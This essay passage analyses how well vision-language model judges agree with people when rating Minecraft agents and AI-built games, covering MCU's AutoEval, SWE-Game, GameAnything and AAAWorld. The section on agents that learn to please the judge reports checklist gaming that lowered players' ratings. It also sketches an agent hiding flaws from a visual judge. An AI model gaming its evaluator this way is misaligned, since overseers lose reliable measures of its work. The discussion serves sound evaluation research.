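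These figures look weaker next to the 50% expected from random guessing. With 120 independent comparisons, guessing would score between about 41% and 59% in 95 studies out of 100. GPT-4V's 62.5% is therefore better than guessing, but the model still disagreed with the majority 45 times. The 52% is indistinguishable from guessing. Corrected for chance, the 62.5% corresponds to a kappa of only 0.25, and the 67% to a kappa of 0.34.

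Ties may have made the single-criterion figures look worse than they should. GPT-4V scores buildings out of ten, so two buildings can easily get the same score, while averages over 49 people almost never tie. Under the paper's definition, a pair counts as a disagreement if it is tied in GPT-4V's scores or the human averages but not both. If GPT-4V tied a quarter of the pairs, 52% agreement overall would mean 69% agreement on the pairs it didn't tie.

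The missing vote counts are a more serious gap, because even a careful human judge would often disagree with the majority when the vote was nearly even.

Zhang and colleagues called evaluation by vision-language models reliable, partly because GPT-4V and the human raters agreed on the best two of the four agents. They ranked the last two in opposite orders. Three of the agents used GPT-4 or GPT-4V to build. People ranked the fourth agent last, but GPT-4V placed it above one of the GPT-4 agents. GPT-4V therefore showed no sign of favouring its own work, a common worry about using models as judges, although four agents are too few to rule this out.

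### What the 91.5% in MCU measures

*MCU* advertises 91.5% alignment between AutoEval and human ratings. The figure comes from 236 pairs of recordings that expert players had compared. It is an F1 score, which for a given answer, such as "A is better", equals

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of times the judge correctly gave that answer, *FP* the number of times it wrongly gave it, and *FN* the number of times it should have given it but didn't. Suppose A is better in ten pairs and B in ten others, and the judge gets eight of the first ten and nine of the second right. Then F1 = 16 / (16 + 1 + 2) = 0.84, close to the plain accuracy of 0.85.

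Zheng and colleagues compared several judges by kind of task:

| Judge | Survive | Build | Craft | Mine | Explore | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | 11 | 45 | 44 | 73 | 0 | 34.6 |
| AutoEval with MiniCPM | 65 | 43 | 80 | 59 | 53 | 60.0 |
| AutoEval with JarvisVLA | 73 | 62 | 73 | 84 | 65 | 71.4 |
| AutoEval with GPT-4o | 100 | 85 | 62 | 73 | 100 | 84.0 |

GPT-4o did much better than MineCLIP on average, but the two tied on mining, and GPT-4o did worse than two smaller open models on crafting. If the pairs were split evenly, each kind of task would have about 47, so gaps of ten or fifteen points between two judges may be due to chance.

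MineCLIP's F1 score of 0 for exploring doesn't necessarily mean that it got every pair wrong. A judge that always answers "B" gets an F1 of 0 when "A is better" is the positive class, even if it is right half the time. The paper doesn't explain how F1 scores were calculated from choices between two videos.

The 91.5% is the average of six F1 scores for AutoEval with GPT-4o, one per heading. Task progress, arguably the most important heading, has the lowest score, at 84.0.

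The test also covered only pairs on which people had a clear preference, because Zheng and colleagues first removed those that raters had called a tie or "both are bad". This is a reasonable way to test whether the judge can recognise a clear winner. But a team comparing two new agents can't remove the close pairs without asking people which ones they are, and BASALT's draws showed that close pairs can be common.

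### How creativity came both first and last

In a second test, people scored single recordings, and Zheng and colleagues correlated their scores with AutoEval's. The two tests rank the headings quite differently:

| Heading | F1 for choosing the better recording | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Task progress | 84 | 0.78 |
| Action control | 96 | 0.76 |
| Task efficiency | 92 | 0.75 |
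| Material usage | 91 | 0.70 |
| Error recognition | 86 | 0.68 |
| Creative attempts | 100 | 0.63 |

Creativity has a perfect F1 and the lowest correlation, probably because most recordings showed hardly any creativity. On MCU's standard set of 100 tasks, AutoEval gave four agents average creativity scores between 4.3% and 6.4%. People comparing two such recordings would mostly answer "both are bad", and those pairs would be excluded from the test. The remaining pairs would have obvious differences, perhaps between an agent and a human player, since the recordings included both.

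A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose people and a model score seven recordings for creativity:

| Recording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Model | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

If people see a clear winner only in the six pairs that include recording 7, the other pairs are dropped and the model gets all six right. But the correlation over the seven recordings is only 0.56, because the model can't tell the first six apart the way people do.

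The perfect score on creativity may also rest on very few pairs. Zheng and colleagues report a total of 236 pairs but no count for each heading. If only ten creativity pairs remained, for instance, getting all ten right would still be consistent with a true accuracy of about 70%.

### Is the model as good as one more person?

AutoEval's correlation was 0.78 for task progress and 0.63 for creativity, compared with 0.83 and 0.69 between two players.

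AutoEval therefore agreed with a player almost as well as another player did, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The paper mentions 227 ratings, but its *p*-values fit samples of about 104 for progress and 70 for creativity, perhaps because the team averaged several ratings of one recording or some headings were left blank. With samples of that size, the 95% intervals for AutoEval's agreement with players run from 0.69 to 0.85 for progress and from 0.46 to 0.75 for creativity, and both include the figure for agreement between players.

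This makes AutoEval roughly as good as one extra rater, but not as good as a panel. A judge that exactly matched the average opinion would reach about 0.91 for progress and 0.83 for creativity, and AutoEval falls well short of both. A team loses little by using it instead of asking one colleague to watch the videos, but loses more by using it instead of paying for a broad panel.

These results are for GPT-4V and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Current models may well judge Minecraft play much better, so the figures are not an estimate of what a model judge can do now.

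### Judging games that agents build

Several studies from 2026 test newer judges on finished games that agents wrote or modified, instead of on agents playing games. The task is still open-ended, and the judge still has to turn images into a verdict that people would accept.

*SWE-Game* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separated what a game does from how it looks. People labelled 1,200 statements about the behaviour and content of 100 games as correct or defective. The team then compared a model that watched video with programs that ran the game and read its internal state.

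| | Programs | Model watching video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour accepted | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Defects detected | 94.3% | 75.4% |
| Average of the two | 92.6% | 78.4% |

The model missed about a quarter of the defects. This isn't surprising, because a game can display spikes correctly but let the player walk through them unharmed, and a viewer can't detect that defect from a video in which nobody touches the spikes.

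A model did much better at judging appearance. Its scores for 200 gameplay clips had a rank correlation of 0.83 with people's ratings. Chen and colleagues therefore use programs to judge behaviour and the model to judge appearance. The same split would suit BASALT's house task, where a program could check the village for damage and a model could judge whether the new house fits in.

In *GameAnything*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to add content to 14 existing games, including Minecraft. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, marked each item on a checklist 0, 0.5 or 1. It used screenshots, readings from the game, a replay of the agent's demonstration, and a separate playtest of up to 40 actions. On 40 submissions that two people had also marked, the judge's overall scores correlated with theirs at 0.87, with an average error of 8.8 points out of 100. The judge gave 71% of the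 checklist items the same mark as the people did.

The judge's accuracy depended heavily on what it could see:

| Evidence | Correlation with people | Average error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game readings only | 0.74 | 17.3 | −14.1 |
| Screenshots only | 0.85 | 10.7 | −7.3 |
| Both | 0.87 | 9.8 | −4.5 |
| Both, plus a playtest and a final review | 0.87 | 8.8 | −1.4 |

The judge was too strict when it had less evidence, probably because it couldn't confirm things that were there. The playtest and review removed most of the remaining bias but didn't improve the correlation.

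### When people play the game themselves

Agreement was far lower in the largest of these studies. In *AAAWorld* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 63 screened players tried 979 versions of AI-made browser games and rated from 0 to 100 how close each came to the commercial game that inspired it. Each version received at least ten ratings, for a total of 11,794.

They compared the players' average ratings with a 41-item checklist, which an agent running GPT-6 Astra completed by testing the game in a browser. The rank correlation was 0.17 overall and 0.03 among the versions that scored at least 80 on the checklist. The checklist could therefore identify broken games but was almost useless for ranking the rest. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, because the players' averages were fairly reliable (0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

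The checklist covers matters such as whether the page loads and the keys respond, so this is mostly a failure of the questions. Zhou and colleagues also tested models that scored quality directly from 16 frames of a person's play. These are the results on 25 groups of games that they had kept out of training:

| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation | Clear pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
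| Qwen3.5-35B | 30.5 | 0.380 | 77.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.8 | 0.381 | 76.3% |
| A reviewer trained on players' ratings | 7.5 | 0.383 | 77.4% |

Training cut the error by more than two thirds but hardly changed the order in which the judge ranked the games. It seems to have taught the judge what marks players typically give. A judge that gave every game the same typical mark could have a fairly small average error, but it would be no use for choosing between two games.

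The three rank correlations are almost identical, although the models are very different. This suggests that the 16 frames limited all three models. On a second set of games the correlations ranged more widely, from 0.29 to 0.40, so the choice of model matters somewhat. But of the four qualities that players graded, playability had the most weight in their overall ratings, and still images don't show whether the steering feels right.

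Letting small models play the game before judging it did not solve the problem, because a judge that plays badly sees little of the game. A trained reviewer with 9 billion parameters ordered 69.8% of clear pairs correctly after playing, while the untrained Qwen3.5-35B ordered only 54.0% correctly.

The difference between these studies probably comes mainly from what the human raters did. In *GameAnything* they filled in the same checklist as the model, using the same evidence, while in *AAAWorld* they played the game and reported how good it was. The correlation of 0.87 in *GameAnything* therefore shows that a model can apply a checklist much as people do, but not that the checklist captures what players care about. *MCU* is closer to *GameAnything*, because its raters watched recordings and scored the same six headings as AutoEval.

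### One taste applied everywhere

A single model judge has a single set of preferences. Running it a hundred times averages out its random errors but not those preferences, whereas adding people to a panel reduces the influence of each person's taste.

Wu and colleagues provide a rare way to see this, because they had judges from three model families score the same saved evidence. These are the average marks for each coding model's submissions:

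| Model that built the content | People | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Mean of the three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.0 | 89.2 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.6 | 75.1 | 81.9 | 75.6 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.3 | 62.9 | 83.3 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 66.0 | 63.5 | 64.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.5 | 51.3 | 57.8 | 52.0 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9 | 43.4 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 52.0 |

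Each of the three judges swapped one pair of neighbours in the human ranking, a different pair in each case, and the mean of the three reproduces the human order. A mixed panel of models can therefore cancel out some individual quirks, much as a panel of people does.

Averaging the judges' scores can't cancel an error that the judges share. Codex and Gemini both gave GPT-5.6 Sol about 14 points more than people did, so the mean is still 10 points too high. Codex runs OpenAI's models and overrated another OpenAI model, but Gemini overrated it just as much, so this isn't obviously favouritism. Claude gave both Claude models slightly lower marks than people did.

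With 40 submissions from six models, each row covers only about seven, so some of these gaps may be chance.

### Details between the frames

AutoEval samples a frame every 1.5 seconds, so an event that lasts half a second has a one-in-three chance of appearing in any frame, and one that lasts a tenth of a second has about a one-in-fifteen chance. Crafting, which consists largely of quick clicks in a small window, was GPT-4o's weakest category, with an F1 of 62. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low score to the fine detail in such tasks.

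More frames would catch more clicks, but some facts never appear on screen. If an agent breaks a fence behind a house and then looks away, the rest of the recording doesn't show the damage. People watching the same video would have the same problem, so high agreement between the model and human raters wouldn't reveal it.

### Agents that learn to please the judge

Fan and colleagues proposed MineCLIP as both an evaluator and a training reward, and their agents learned most of 12 test tasks from it. Zheng and colleagues also built their software so that AutoEval's scores can serve as a reward. A good judge would provide the reward that open-ended tasks lack, but training against a judge also gives an agent millions of chances to find behaviour that the judge scores too highly.

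Zhou and colleagues measured a mild version of this. GPT-6 Astra built 15 games with each of two coding tools, then revised them over three rounds using one of four kinds of feedback. These are the average changes, in points out of 100:

| Feedback | Checklist score | Players' rating |
|---|---|---|
| The checklist report | +4.0 | −3.4 |
| Fixed instructions | +2.3 | −0.3 |
| Notes from developers | +2.5 | +3.2 |
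| Players' scores and comments | +2.9 | +5.1 |

When the agent revised games to satisfy the checklist, their checklist scores rose but they became worse to play. This took only three rounds, without any training on the score. A team that looked only at the checklist would have picked the one kind of feedback that clearly made the games worse.

The advantage of player feedback is probably smaller than it looks, because 159 of the 420 final ratings in that group came from players who had given feedback on the same game earlier. Without those players, player feedback's lead over checklist feedback fell from 8.9 points to 3.7 with one coding tool and from 7.9 to 5.0 with the other.

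A vision-language model that judges appearance might be more robust than a functional checklist, or it might fail in stranger ways. For example, a Minecraft agent could learn to end every episode facing the only wall it built well, so that the judge doesn't see the rest. The safeguards for surrogate metrics would also help here, starting with a second judge that the agent never trains on.

### What consistency is worth

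The usual reply to the objection about taste is that a single model at least applies the same standard to every agent, whereas each crowd of raters is different. Zheng and colleagues make this argument for AutoEval.

There is good evidence that a vision-language model's scores are repeatable. Wu and colleagues evaluated 47 submissions three times each, with a fresh playtest every time, and the scores had a consistency of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical scores. In *SWE-Game*, repeated visual scores for the same clip had a standard deviation of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using a fixed model would also avoid a problem with the settlement judges, who got bored with local building materials after four years.

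GPT-4o writes AutoEval's criteria, so to compare agents consistently, a team has to save the criteria and reuse them. Otherwise, two agents may be judged by different criteria on the same task. The team also has to keep using the same version of GPT-4o, which becomes impossible once the provider withdraws it.

A perfectly repeatable judge can still be unfair. Suppose a model takes ten points off every house made of dark wood. If two agents both build in dark wood, they lose the same amount and the comparison between them is still fair. If one of them builds in birch instead, the judge may prefer its house because of the wood, and will repeat that error every time. A human panel with mixed tastes would make more random errors but might well get the average right.

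Consistency is therefore much more useful for comparing successive versions of one agent whose style hardly changes than for ranking agents that build in very different ways.

Disagreement between model judges may help show where human raters are most needed. In the *GameAnything* comparison, the three judges' average marks differed by 20 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 13 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but by less than 7 for each of the other four models. Those two were also the only models for which the judges' mean was more than half a point from the human mark. Six models are too few to establish a rule, but a team with a small budget for human raters could reasonably start with the episodes on which its model judges disagree.
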